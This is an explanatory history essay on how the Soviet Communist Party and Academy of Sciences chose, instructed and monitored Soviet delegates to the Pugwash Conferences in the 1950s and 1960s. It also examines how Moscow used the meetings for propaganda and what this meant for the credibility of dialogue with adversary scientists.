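# Soviet state use of the Pugwash conferences and the credibility of dialogue with an adversary's scientists

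## What was Pugwash, and why did it need Soviet scientists?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash) are private, invitation-only meetings where scientists from rival states discuss nuclear weapons and related dangers. The first took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and they continue today. During the Cold War, senior physicists from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had a rare chance at these meetings to argue about disarmament for several days without negotiating on anyone's behalf. In 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it until 1973.

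Critics of Pugwash said that the Soviet government picked the Soviet participants, told them what to argue and then used the results as propaganda. In their view, Western scientists who believed they were talking to colleagues were really talking to the Soviet state. Judging that complaint requires some knowledge of the conferences' origins, which were more closely tied to Communist politics than their founders liked to publicize.

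### The Manifesto

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific went badly wrong, and fallout reached people living in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat well outside the exclusion zone. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what a war with such weapons would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Russell thought the first step towards preventing such a war was an authoritative statement of scientific opinion.

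Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate in chemistry and a member of the French Communist Party since 1942, wrote to Russell afterwards. Russell was a firm anti-communist who in the late 1940s had favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of nuclear energy. But he wanted Joliot-Curie as an ally because of his politics, and Time magazine quoted him as especially pleased with the letter since its author was "a noted Communist". In February 1955 Russell explained to Joliot-Curie that the signatories should not all share the same politics and the text should blame neither side, because otherwise half the world would dismiss it.

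Joliot-Curie wanted a large international conference of scientists to follow, as he had urged since the early 1950s. Russell told Albert Einstein that such a meeting would take too long to arrange, run into visa problems and end in disagreement, and that a very few eminent people would achieve more. Joliot-Curie prevailed, and the opening, which says that scientists "should assemble in conference", entered the draft that April, after Russell had discussed the text with Eric Burhop, a London physicist who worked closely with Joliot-Curie.

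Einstein endorsed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto shortly before his death on 18 April 1955. Joliot-Curie kept asking for changes until July, and a deputy signed for him on the eve of publication, after Russell had agreed to add a couple of qualifying notes. Russell presented the manifesto on 9 July at a press conference in Caxton Hall, London. Pugwash's *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) includes a recording. Eleven people had signed, nine of them Nobel laureates. They urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully.

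No Soviet scientist signed. Rotblat later recalled that Russell had invited people from the Soviet Union, China and India who "for various reasons" did not sign, which left the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld as the only signatory from a Communist country. According to surviving papers, Russell had sent the April draft to Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a Moscow physicist and an old friend of Joliot-Curie from their years in Marie Curie's laboratory. Skobeltsyn was away in Paris and found the letter only in June. He drafted a reply and submitted it to the leadership of the Communist Party on 25 June, two weeks before the launch. The leadership let him send a cautious answer, in which he accepted the main idea but wanted the signatories to meet first and agree on the wording.

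### Why a Soviet physicist needed permission

Three Soviet institutions matter in this history. The Academy of Sciences ran the leading research institutes, and the Soviet Pugwash group later worked under it. The Central Committee, the leading body of the Communist Party, stood above the Academy, approved delegations and set the line they were to take. Its inner circle, the Politburo (called the Presidium between 1952 and 1966), made the more important decisions. The KGB, the security service, monitored Soviet citizens who met foreigners.

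The practice of asking the party first predated Pugwash and was not specific to it. The historians da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov traced several such requests through the archives in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. When the international union of chemists invited the Academy to nominate a vice-president after the war, the proposal passed through at least four lower levels of bureaucracy before the Central Committee approved a candidate. In 1948 Soviet astronomers travelled to a congress in Zurich with written instructions that included resisting any "reactionary" political use of the meeting and seeking official status for the Russian language. By then, permission to attend conferences abroad had become so slow that it usually came after the deadline.

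Fear of leaks explains much of this. Many of the best physicists had worked on weapons, and in 1947 a Soviet medical delegation's visit to the United States had ended in public accusations of espionage. The rules loosened quickly after Stalin's death in March 1953. In August 1955 a large Soviet delegation, including nuclear researchers who had until recently lived in strict secrecy, attended a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. But da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov found that the Academy still needed a Politburo decision, in July 1956, to join the international union of physicists.

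So anyone who wanted Soviet scientists at a conference also had to persuade the Soviet state. To do this, Russell and the British physicist Cecil Powell met Aleksandr Topchiev in the Welsh village of Chirk on 25 October 1956. Topchiev was a chemist, the Academy's chief scientific secretary and a party member since 1932. According to Topchiev's notes for Moscow, Russell told him that the success of the planned conference, and the authority of its resolutions, depended on the presence of distinguished Soviet scientists. Russell also assured him that the participants would meet as scientists and leave disputed political questions aside. He then asked what Topchiev thought of the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. Topchiev answered that he could hardly say, because Chirk had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

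Russell had good reason to insist on Soviet scientists. Two powers were racing each other, and a group of scientists from only one of them would have amounted to a domestic lobby, or to a Western manoeuvre in Soviet eyes. Eminence mattered too, because a junior researcher from Leningrad could have discussed fallout but, unlike Topchiev, could not have relayed the conversation to decision-makers at home. The party standing that made Topchiev worth inviting also made him suspect, and no choice of guests would have removed that difficulty.

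Russell and his colleagues first planned to meet in India in January 1957. When money ran short and the Suez and Hungarian crises made travel difficult, they turned to the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had offered to pay for a meeting at his summer home in Pugwash. Twenty-two scientists gathered there from 7 to 10 July. Moscow sent four people: Topchiev, Skobeltsyn, the radiation specialist Aleksandr Kuzin, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who travelled as translator and aide and also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

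### How the conferences worked

Pugwash had no formal membership. A scientist became a "Pugwashite" by attending a conference, with no promise of a second invitation. The Continuing Committee, a small international group that first met in London in December 1957, decided whom to invite and relied heavily on personal recommendation. Its original five members were Russell, Powell, Rotblat, Skobeltsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, the American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1958 it grew to nine, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, and from 1962 it took in members from other countries.

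A conference lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers beforehand and discussed them in plenary sessions, and from 1961 they also regularly split into working groups on particular problems. Outside the room, they were not to attribute anything said there to a named speaker. The committee set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and filled the evenings with banquets, concerts and walks, because Russians and Americans might say more to each other in informal settings. Between conferences, national groups continued the work at home and sent the committee annual reports and some money. There were ten such groups by 1962 and about thirty a decade later.

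The discussions were closed, but the conferences also issued public statements. The best-known early example is the Vienna Declaration of 1958, a six-page text on ending the arms race and on the responsibilities of scientists. Newspapers in any country could print the declaration and interpret it as they wished, but the arguments behind it remained private.

Rotblat did much of the daily work. Born in Warsaw, he had come to Liverpool to study under the physicist James Chadwick, and in 1944 he went to Los Alamos to work on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb. He left before the war ended, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. By then, American security officers suspected him of spying. He then moved into medical physics in London and became an authority on radiation. Russell asked him to chair the 1955 press conference so that he could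 answer the scientific questions. Rotblat helped to organise the first meeting, was Secretary General until 1973 and remained Pugwash's best-known figure until his death in 2005.

Rotblat told the London conference of 1962 that participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves". The founders believed that scientists could set national loyalties aside while they argued, because they shared a training and a way of weighing evidence. They knew that this was an ideal. Participants took their own side's positions at every meeting, and more so in a crisis. But the claim that they came as individuals gave Western scientists a reason to attend, and it allowed both groups to explore ideas without any government having to endorse them. Such talks later came to be called Track II dialogue, meaning talks on matters of state between people who do not formally represent their governments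 ("Track I" is ordinary diplomacy). The definition depends only on formal status, so a participant may still be acting on a government's instructions.

### "Peace" as a suspect word

In 1957, a group of scientists campaigning for peace with Soviet colleagues reminded Western officials of the World Peace Council. The Council, founded in Warsaw in November 1950 with Joliot-Curie as president, claimed to speak for peace-loving people everywhere. Moscow supplied much of its money and some of its headquarters staff, and Soviet delegates received party instructions before each meeting of its leadership. The movement's main campaign of 1950, the Stockholm Appeal, was a petition for an absolute ban on nuclear weapons. The organisers counted hundreds of millions of signatures, including those of the entire adult population of the Soviet Union. The Americans would have lost more from a ban because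 they then held far more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet government was refusing the inspections on its own territory that might have made a ban enforceable.

The standard term for such a body is a front organisation, meaning one that presents itself as independent while a government or party secretly controls it. Joliot-Curie's loyalties were also in doubt. In April 1950 he told a congress of the French Communist Party that Communist scientists would never give their science for a war against the Soviet Union, and later that month the French government dismissed him as head of its atomic energy commission. A year later the government barred the council from setting up its headquarters in Paris.

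The council took Soviet money and mostly followed Soviet policy, but Joliot-Curie, its president, would not say something about physics that he believed to be false. In January 1955, the month he first wrote to Russell, he told a council meeting in Vienna that nuclear war could destroy all human life. Party critics in Moscow had been attacking that idea as too pessimistic about socialism's chances of surviving a war, and the Soviet representatives received urgent orders to make him back down. He refused and, according to one Soviet colleague, would have resigned rather than give in. He repeated the statement in Helsinki that June.

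Joliot-Curie was also president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which scientists' associations from fourteen countries had founded in London in 1946. Its constitution opened it to scientists of every political view, but Communists were prominent among its leaders. The federation did more than Russell to keep the idea of a conference alive. Russell's interest flagged again in the autumn of 1955, and Burhop did much of the organising on the federation's behalf and worked to secure the Soviet delegation. The public learned hardly anything of this. Burhop travelled to Nova Scotia as technical support and kept his name off the closing statement, because adding it to Powell's would have made the British group look too left-wing.

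In *Physics Today*, Rotblat (2001) credited Russell with starting Pugwash, which was generous, since Russell had argued against holding a conference at all. Rotblat added that he and Rabinowitch had already worked out an agenda for a conference of their own by 1955. That agenda matters more for the critics' case, because it means the idea also came from Westerners with no ties to the federation. Communists did a great deal to bring about the first meeting, and they did so together with people who distrusted them.

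### Three different charges

The case against Pugwash usually bundles together three accusations that call for different evidence.

The mildest charge is that the Soviet participants acted on instructions. Directives, travel approvals and reports in the party archives can show whether this is true, and the answer may vary by person and year. But acting on instructions proves less than critics have assumed. The Soviet astronomers who went to Zurich in 1948 carried written orders, and the International Astronomical Union did not become a Soviet organisation as a result. A speaker under instructions can also be sincere, since people are sometimes told to say what they already think.

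A separate accusation is that the meetings served Soviet propaganda. This could be true even if every participant spoke freely, because an honest appeal by Western scientists to stop nuclear tests was useful to the Soviet government whenever it was proposing a test ban itself. The relevant evidence is how officials and newspapers in Moscow used the conference statements.

The most serious charge is that Pugwash was a front controlled by Moscow. To establish this, a critic has to look at who chose the guests, who paid and who wrote the statements. One of the five members of the first Continuing Committee was Soviet, as were three of the nine from 1958. These figures do not rule out secret control, which would hardly show in a list of members, but they mean the critic must show either that British and American members took Moscow's orders too, or that the Soviet members could regularly get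 their way against them.

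## Were the Soviet participants directed by the state?

The state directed the Soviet participants at the early conferences. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020), a historian's study based on the Soviet Pugwash group's papers in the archive of the Academy of Sciences, describes much the same routine from one conference to the next. The party leadership approved the delegates, and the Academy gave them written directives on what to argue. An aide who also worked for the KGB travelled with them, and afterwards the head of the delegation reported back. It is much harder to say how far these arrangements determined what the scientists did abroad.

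Some Western participants had always assumed that the state directed the Soviet delegates. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet delegates always presented their government's position, while Westerners could say what they personally thought. He still thought the Soviet delegates were worth talking to, because they were close enough to power to give him direct access to Soviet policy-making.

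### Names, directives and reports

*The USSR Academy of Sciences and Soviet Scientific Diplomacy*, by the Russian historian Tikhonov (2026), describes a 1955 ruling by the party's Presidium that every delegation going abroad, whatever its purpose, had to come before the Central Committee. Party officials checked who was going and why, and then either the Presidium or the Secretariat, which ran the party's daily business, approved the list. The Academy could decide very little alone. When the International Mathematical Union raised its fees in 1963, the Academy's president had to ask the Central Committee for about $260 more.

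Pugwash invited people by name, which made the party's control more awkward there than at an ordinary congress. For the first conference, Russell invited the physicist Petr Kapitsa and a colleague, Nikolai Nuzhdin. According to the historian Doubravka Olšáková (2020), in *Czechoslovak Ambitions and Soviet Politics*, Moscow kept both men at home and sent scientists of its own choosing. So from the first meeting, Western participants could not count on seeing the people they had asked for. Kapitsa eventually took part in 1960, when the conference was held in Moscow.

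Once the party had decided who would attend, the Academy's Presidium (its governing board, not the party's) issued the directives. Such briefings were routine, but Lüscher singles out the detail of the twelve-page directives for the second Pugwash conference, held at Lac Beauport in Quebec in the spring of 1958.

The delegates' main task at Lac Beauport was to "mobilize scientists" for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to nuclear tests. They were to say that Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous October, had opened a new era in which mankind had to choose between peaceful coexistence and thermonuclear war. Everyone at the table would have seen the connection, since a rocket that put a satellite into orbit could also reach an American city. The delegates also had to keep to a strict distinction on radiation, saying that fallout from weapons tests threatened people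 with cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage but that peaceful nuclear installations posed no danger.

The Academy wanted the delegates to persuade that September's conference in Kitzbühel, Austria, to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East, where American troops had landed in Lebanon in July. It also told them to use the meeting for "propaganda" about Soviet achievements in science and technology. In official Soviet usage the word was respectable and meant something close to "publicity".

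For the conference at Baden, near Vienna, in the summer of 1959, the Academy instructed its delegates to insist on a complete and permanent end to all nuclear tests as fast as possible. They were also to rebut the "unjustified" American and British objections about weak controls and about explosions underground or at high altitude. The three nuclear powers had not tested a weapon for more than half a year, and their diplomats in Geneva were arguing over a permanent treaty. Much of that argument was about how to verify compliance. Rotblat later described the discussions at Baden as very heated, with Americans and Soviets accusing each other.

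The instruction on controls does the most damage to the idea of scientists meeting as scientists. Whether instruments could detect a small explosion deep underground was a technical question on which the two sides might have learned from each other, but the Academy had answered it in advance. The instruction on peaceful reactors has the same fault because, as Lüscher points out, Soviet research on the effects of low doses of radiation was only beginning in 1958. A physicist can repeat his government's view of Lebanon and remain credible as a physicist, but orders about what the evidence in his own field means are a more serious threat to his credibility.

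A report followed each conference. A month after the first meeting, Topchiev told the Academy's Presidium that there had been fierce political disagreements, especially between the American and Soviet delegates. He said little more about them, but added that scientists with different convictions could find a "common language" when they discussed the vital interests of mankind. Lüscher thinks Topchiev mentioned the disagreements to assure the Academy that the delegation had conceded nothing, and the common language to justify sending it again.

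Soviet officials did not think they had complete control over their scientists abroad, although they appeared to on paper. The State Committee for Cultural Relations, which supervised foreign exchanges, complained to the Central Committee that scientists were often passive at meetings abroad and that some never handed in a report. It criticised the Academy's people most often, though Tikhonov suggests this may be only because they travelled most. The complaint was about scientific travel in general, and the Pugwash delegations were small, senior and diligent about their reports. Even so, the directives do not show what the delegates said at the meetings.

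### Topchiev and Pavlichenko

Aleksandr Topchiev (1907–1962) led the Soviet delegation at the first three conferences and again in Moscow in 1960. He was deputy minister for higher education from 1947 to 1949, before he rose to the top of the Academy. The American historian Alexander Vucinich described his job there in the early 1950s as protecting Stalinist designs for Soviet science. After Stalin's death he was one of the first academicians to travel abroad regularly, and he sent long accounts of his trips to the Central Committee and sometimes to Khrushchev.

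He was also a senior officer of the institution that issued the directives, so he may well have helped write the instructions he carried out. That makes it hard to see him as a scientist under orders.

Vladimir Pavlichenko (1923–1991) was involved with Pugwash for much longer. Lüscher relies on earlier historians, not the Academy's files, for evidence of Pavlichenko's KGB connection. Besides translating and watching, Pavlichenko co-wrote several Soviet books about the movement in the 1960s. In September 1986, Pugwash's Geneva office (1986) wrote to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, that Pavlichenko was back in Geneva for the arms negotiations. He had called that morning and stressed that he and a colleague had arranged Meselson's trip to Moscow, each through a separate channel. By then he had been dealing with Western scientists for almost thirty years, and some of them evidently found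 him useful, whatever they believed about his KGB connection.

### Two accounts of the Moscow conference

In October 1959 Topchiev proposed to the Central Committee that Pugwash meet in Moscow the following year, which he said would be "politically advantageous for us". The committee agreed, but the organisers postponed the meeting twice, mainly because of the American presidential election, and it opened on 27 November 1960. The Soviet delegation was the largest so far. Besides Kapitsa, it included the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and Vasily Emelyanov, who headed the state committee on atomic energy.

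The official conference statement described the discussions as cordial and constructive. In their internal report from that December, however, the Soviet delegates wrote that arguments with the Americans and accusations from them had shaped the conference from the beginning. They named Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, as someone who repeatedly provoked disputes. They also assured their superiors that they had kept to the party line.

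Neither the public statement nor the Soviet delegates' report to the party can be taken at face value. People who have to agree on a public text tend to leave out their quarrels. The Soviet delegates had the opposite incentive, because a report of friendly conversation might have made the party wonder what they had given away. Their description of the smaller Soviet-American meeting after the conference, which began the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS), is more believable because it is mixed. They found the Americans politically biased but called the discussion candid and thought the new channel valuable. Most likely the arguments in Moscow were real and both sides still thought the meeting worth having.

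Petrova (2025) supports the delegates' own account on one point. In *The 1960 Pugwash Conference in Moscow in the Context of Soviet Cultural Diplomacy*, a study from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, she found that the delegation's arguments on general and complete disarmament and on nuclear tests fully matched the guidelines it had received from the party. She adds that the Soviet authorities regarded many of the foreign guests as opinion leaders who would see the country's peaceful intentions for themselves and describe them at home.

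Petrova and Lüscher disagree about the publicity. Lüscher describes a press campaign and notes that the newspaper *Izvestia* put the conference on its front page. Petrova calls the coverage in the central press modest and says it dealt mainly with Cyrus Eaton's arrival and the participants' praise for Soviet successes in space. Both could be right, since modest coverage can include a front page, but the coverage was evidently not on the scale of the campaign the party had ordered after the first conference in 1957.

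### Where Topchiev used his own judgement

At Kitzbühel in 1958, Topchiev read out a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev. The audience applauded, but some of the Westerners took the telegram as proof that Soviet scientists merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev reported to the Academy that he and his colleagues had persuaded these critics that it showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. His account is the only evidence that they persuaded anyone, and it was a convenient one to give the Academy because it confirmed the Academy's importance.

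At the Pugwash conference in Lac Beauport, the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born veteran of the American bomb project, suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. Topchiev liked the idea. A few months later, in June 1958, he took it to Khrushchev together with Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister in charge of it. They attached a memorandum on subjects ranging from troop cuts to international trade, in which they asked for more exchange of scientific ideas and people between the two blocs. The party's Presidium agreed on 17 June, but the meeting did not take place that year.

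The most revealing document is a note from the following year. In September 1959 Szilard wrote to Khrushchev through Topchiev and enclosed his latest Pugwash paper. Szilard was a well-known opponent of the arms race, but he believed that the two powers could keep the peace through a "balance of terror", with each keeping enough nuclear weapons to deter the other. This contradicted Soviet policy, which called for complete disarmament.

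Topchiev forwarded everything to the Central Committee on 9 October with a covering note. He wrote that Szilard was in effect asking for nuclear weapons to become legal and had proposed a "cynical price list" of cities for mutual destruction. But he advised against printing the paper in the Soviet press, because the editors would have to attach a sharp criticism, which would hardly help relations with a Pugwash participant. Khrushchev did not answer the letter.

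This small episode shows Topchiev making a choice. He passed an unwelcome argument to the people who disliked it most and protected his relationship with its author, when he could have kept the paper to himself or recommended a public denunciation. Less charitably, he also helped to keep an American's views from Soviet readers in order to preserve a useful contact, and the note contains no sign that he disagreed with official policy.

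He sometimes also advocated that policy directly. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, Topchiev wrote an indignant letter to Eugene Rabinowitch. He sent copies to members of the Continuing Committee and urged them to publicly criticize American foreign policy. Rabinowitch replied that everyone was very unhappy about the setback to relations, a much weaker response than Topchiev had asked for.

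### The Czechoslovak case

Soviet control extended to the scientists of allied countries. In July 1960 František Šorm, the president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, received an invitation to the Moscow conference and decided to ignore it. Olšáková found that the Soviet authorities forced the Central Committee of the Czechoslovak Communist Party to reverse his decision and dictated which Czechoslovak scientists would travel. Theodor Němec, who became secretary of the Czechoslovak Pugwash committee, was a long-term agent of both the Czechoslovak and the Soviet intelligence services.

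The Czechoslovak group was less docile than its beginning might suggest. After hosting a conference at Karlovy Vary in September 1964, its members wanted to set up a peace research institute for Eastern Europe. Party officials had no interest in the institute and strongly criticized the delegation's report. Under pressure from Moscow, the Czechoslovak leadership then cancelled the planned follow-ups, including a May 1965 visit to Prague by three Harvard professors, Doty, Henry Kissinger and Marshall Shulman.

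The scientists kept pressing, and the party eventually let them resume work on European security. The Soviet authorities also agreed to two Pugwash study groups based on Czechoslovak plans, one on security in Europe and one on biological weapons. The microbiologist Ivan Málek, a leading figure in the Czechoslovak group, later had to give up his academic career because of his part in the Prague Spring, the reform movement that Soviet troops crushed in 1968.

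The party's vetoes in 1964 and 1965 are good evidence that the Czechoslovak participants had ideas of their own, because a government has no need to overrule people who only repeat its views. They also show that the party limited how far the participants could take those ideas. This evidence does not show that the same was true of their Soviet colleagues, who lived under a different party leadership and did not experience a reform period like the Prague Spring.

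### After 1962

After Topchiev died in December 1962, Vladimir Kirillin, a physicist and party official, took over the Soviet group. The physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov (1913–1973) replaced him in 1964. According to Lüscher, the Soviet participants under Millionshchikov found more and more ways to set their own agendas and deepened their contacts with foreign colleagues. But Lüscher says this in the closing lines of a study that stops in 1960, and gives few details.

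Tikhonov's research, by contrast, suggests that the state did direct Soviet participants. On 28 May 1964 officials met at the Central Committee to discuss how to strengthen Soviet propaganda through international organisations. The Academy itself proposed that delegations be briefed more thoroughly and that their members carry out specific propaganda tasks, such as appearing in the foreign media. In return it asked for simpler travel approvals, so that its delegations would stop arriving late at conferences or missing them. Tikhonov sees 1964 as a turning point, after which the party expected delegates to be disciplined advocates and not just to make a good impression abroad.

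These findings could be reconciled. By 1970 about 4,200 people from the Academy were travelling abroad each year, and rules for that many travellers may not have greatly constrained a few senior men whom the leadership trusted. The Academy may also have offered propaganda to get permits signed. Tikhonov notes that its administrators had learned to justify foreign contacts in terms that appealed to party officials. So the Soviet participants plausibly had more latitude under Millionshchikov, but confirming this would require comparing the directives of the later 1960s with those of 1958.

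### Mouthpieces, intermediaries or independent scientists?

The Soviet participants were largely mouthpieces in their formal speeches, as critics of Pugwash believed. Directives laid down a line, and the delegates followed it in Moscow in 1960. But Topchiev also took American proposals to the Soviet leadership and gave advice on how to treat an American whose views the party detested.

The evidence gives less support to the founders' hope that participants would come as independent individuals. Lüscher reports no case in which a Soviet delegate openly contradicted the government at a conference. This is partly because the people most likely to speak freely did not get to go. Moscow kept Kapitsa from attending in 1957, and *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026) recounts how the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov addressed the conferences by letter in 1975 and 1982.

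Lüscher describes the Soviet scientists as having dual loyalties, because they belonged both to the party and to an international community of colleagues and had to satisfy both. They presented themselves to Westerners as concerned scientists with influence at home, while in their reports they "spoke Bolshevik", the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase for using official vocabulary to show loyalty. This reading, which treats them as loyal intermediaries, fits more of the evidence than either alternative.

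The view that the Soviet participants were intermediaries, loyal to both the party and their colleagues, is hard to disprove, because a hostile speech can be read as loyalty to the party and a considerate note as loyalty to colleagues. A real test would be an occasion when the two loyalties conflicted and a Soviet participant sided with his colleagues against the party's interests. The record up to 1960 contains no such occasion. Topchiev's note on Szilard comes closest, but it did the party no harm. If these men were intermediaries, they acted within limits set by the party.

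None of this shows whether the Soviet participants meant what they said. Topchiev may have been sincere when he called the fight to keep atomic energy peaceful a "sacred duty" in a radio interview in early 1955, more than two years before the first conference.

### What the files leave out

The Academy's directives and the delegates' reports contain little about the walks and dinners between sessions. The Academy wrote the directives before the conferences began, and the delegates wrote their reports for people who could stop them from travelling again, so a delegate who had admitted a doubt over dinner had good reason to leave it out. Lüscher concedes that little evidence of the informal talks survives. Pavlichenko may have recorded such things for the KGB, but his notes would probably not be in the Academy's archive.

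Donald Brennan, an arms control specialist at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation near New York, took notes on his private conversations at the two Pugwash conferences in Cambridge and London in August and September 1962. He circulated them to a few readers in May 1963 as *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*. Brennan (1963) is especially useful because he tried the same idea on four Soviet participants in turn.

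At lunch, General Nikolai Talensky remarked that a divisional commander who was about to lose his division might fire his nuclear weapons without permission. Brennan asked what he would think of a lock on the weapon whose combination only a higher headquarters could supply. Talensky joked that somebody clever would find a way round it in the field. Emelyanov replied that a war could start all the same. The physicist Igor Tamm, as far as Brennan remembered, fell back on the need for general and complete disarmament. Lev Artsimovich, whom Brennan understood to be in charge of Soviet fusion power research, looked at a sketch of the scheme for about half a minute and pointed out that the headquarters would then become a very attractive target. Brennan gave him the sketch, and Artsimovich put it in his pocket. Brennan had never before met a Russian who answered such a question purely on its merits.

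The four men belonged to the same delegation and presumably had the same instructions, so the difference between them must have come from temperament, knowledge or confidence. The notes also show the limits of their freedom. Topchiev, Talensky and Pavlichenko sat on the board of a planned East-West journal on arms control and seemed keen to see it published, but in London they had to tell the other editors that no Russian edition could circulate in the Soviet Union, at least at first. Brennan thought they said so reluctantly, and guessed that officials at home had objected to distributing papers they could not veto. Topchiev also gave a speech to the full London conference that blamed Western imperialism for his country's troubles, and Brennan had the impression that it embarrassed some of the other Russians.

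People are not always honest in private. In one of the smaller working groups, Talensky said that the Soviet Union already had plenty of mobile missiles, which an enemy could not easily destroy. Brennan warned his readers that the general might not know whether this was true, or might have said it expecting an American to write it down and pass it on. Brennan's notes are also biased, since he thought best of the Russian who would discuss nuclear war in the terms American strategists used. Tamm may simply have thought that disarmament was the better subject.

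### The Russian committee today

The Russian Pugwash Committee is still under the Presidium of the Academy of Sciences, as its Soviet predecessor was. In January 2025 its chairman was Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, a national nuclear research centre named after the physicist who backed Topchiev's proposal in 1958. In *The "New World Reality" and the History of the Pugwash Movement*, the Russian Pugwash Committee (2025) announced that Kovalchuk had devoted part of his television programme the previous month to the movement's history and the committee's work. His guest was Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister.

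The committee is clearly close to the government, since its chairman runs a national nuclear institute and interviews a deputy foreign minister on television. Outsiders cannot check whether its members also travel with written instructions. Historians could read the directives of the 1950s only after the Soviet archives partly opened in the 1990s.

The Russian account of the early years has come to leave out awkward details. The website Scientific Russia, which draws on the committee's history, says that Pugwash scientists never claim to represent a particular country. It lists Pavlichenko among the Soviet participants of 1957 under his Academy title, assistant chief scientific secretary, and does not mention the KGB.

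## What did Moscow gain from the meetings?

The Soviet leadership began to use Pugwash for publicity less than a month after the first conference ended. The campaign inside the Soviet Union was large, and historians can follow it almost day by day in surviving documents. There is much less evidence that the conferences won the Soviet government support abroad. American diplomats worried more about the conference statements, because they suspected that the Soviet participants had shifted the wording towards Moscow's policy.

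### The campaign of August 1957

The idea of using scientists' opinions came from the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. He told the Central Committee that more and more scientists around the world wanted to stop nuclear tests, and suggested that the party cite them when it repeated its own demand for disarmament. Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* quotes his reasoning that the "authoritative opinion of scientists" had a great influence on the public.

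On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee agreed and ordered newspapers to cover Pugwash extensively. It also told Soviet scientists to hold, as quickly as possible, a large conference of their own on banning nuclear weapons. The men who had just returned from Nova Scotia were to promote this conference among their new Western acquaintances.

In a five-page statement, 198 Soviet scientists called for an immediate ban on nuclear weapons, mentioned Pugwash as a positive step, and strongly supported a Soviet proposal to halt nuclear tests without requiring inspections. *Izvestia* printed the statement on 13 August and *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, the next day. On 16 August each paper ran an article by one of the participants, Topchiev in *Pravda* and Skobeltsyn in *Izvestia*. The articles were so alike that somebody had presumably coordinated them.

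The conference opened on 6 September with more than 2,000 scientists and scholars in the House of Unions in Moscow. Nikolai Semenov, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, told them Soviet scientists were happy that their government agreed with them about atomic weapons and tests. The newspapers published the meeting's resolution the following day. It appealed for peace and noted that the Soviet Union had just tested intercontinental missiles, a reminder that Lüscher reads as an implicit warning.

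Almost none of the people who signed or applauded had been to Pugwash. The statement from Nova Scotia contained points that suited Soviet policy, but in June, before the scientists met, the Soviet government had already proposed a halt to nuclear tests without inspection. The party used the reputation of a small international meeting to support a policy it already had. Western participants could not have prevented this by arguing better at the July meeting.

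The foreigners were valuable because Soviet readers would have expected Soviet academicians to agree with the government. In late 1955 the magazine *Ogonek* had already introduced Russell as a self-declared anti-communist who nevertheless supported Soviet positions on disarmament. His endorsement was more useful than one from Joliot-Curie. Lüscher found that popular reports on Pugwash followed the same pattern and blurred any differences between the conferences and the party, though nobody knows how many readers were convinced.

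### Publicity abroad

Gromyko also wanted to influence opinion in other countries. He expected an international appeal by scientists to strengthen the movement against nuclear tests around the world. The order to advertise the Moscow meeting through Western contacts and the directives for later conferences served the same purpose. Aleksandr Shveitser, a Soviet translator who worked at many of the conferences, recalled in his memoirs that the leadership did not take seriously Cyrus Eaton's offers to mediate between the superpowers. It wanted the publicity that came with a friendly American millionaire, and gave him the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960.

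The intention is clear enough, but the results look meagre, at least in the United States. One traceable success came in November 1957, when Eugene Rabinowitch published an optimistic summary of the Soviet press reaction in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its American readers could take the August campaign as an encouraging sign, although the party had ordered it. But the *Bulletin* was a specialist magazine whose readers already cared about the subject.

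The general press was less helpful to Moscow. The *New York Times* put the first conference on its front page, but by 1966 Eaton was complaining that publicity had dried up, and he blamed militant anti-communists within Pugwash. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov protested in *Izvestia* that American newspapers were calling it a "sly maneuver of the Soviet Government". The political scientist Matthew Evangelista recalls in his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Pugwash was not widely known even when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Americans rarely heard of it, and when they did, someone was usually accusing it of Communist sympathies.

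That is little to gain from a propaganda campaign, and some people in Moscow may have thought so too. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, by then the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report on the movement's first fifteen years to justify continued government support. The need for such a report suggests that the benefits were not obvious.

### The disputed statements

The 1957 campaign did not require Soviet participants to change anything the conferences published, but American officials came to believe that the participants were doing this too. In *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, the historian Paul Rubinson (2020) reports finding the officials' complaints in the papers of the American Pugwash group.

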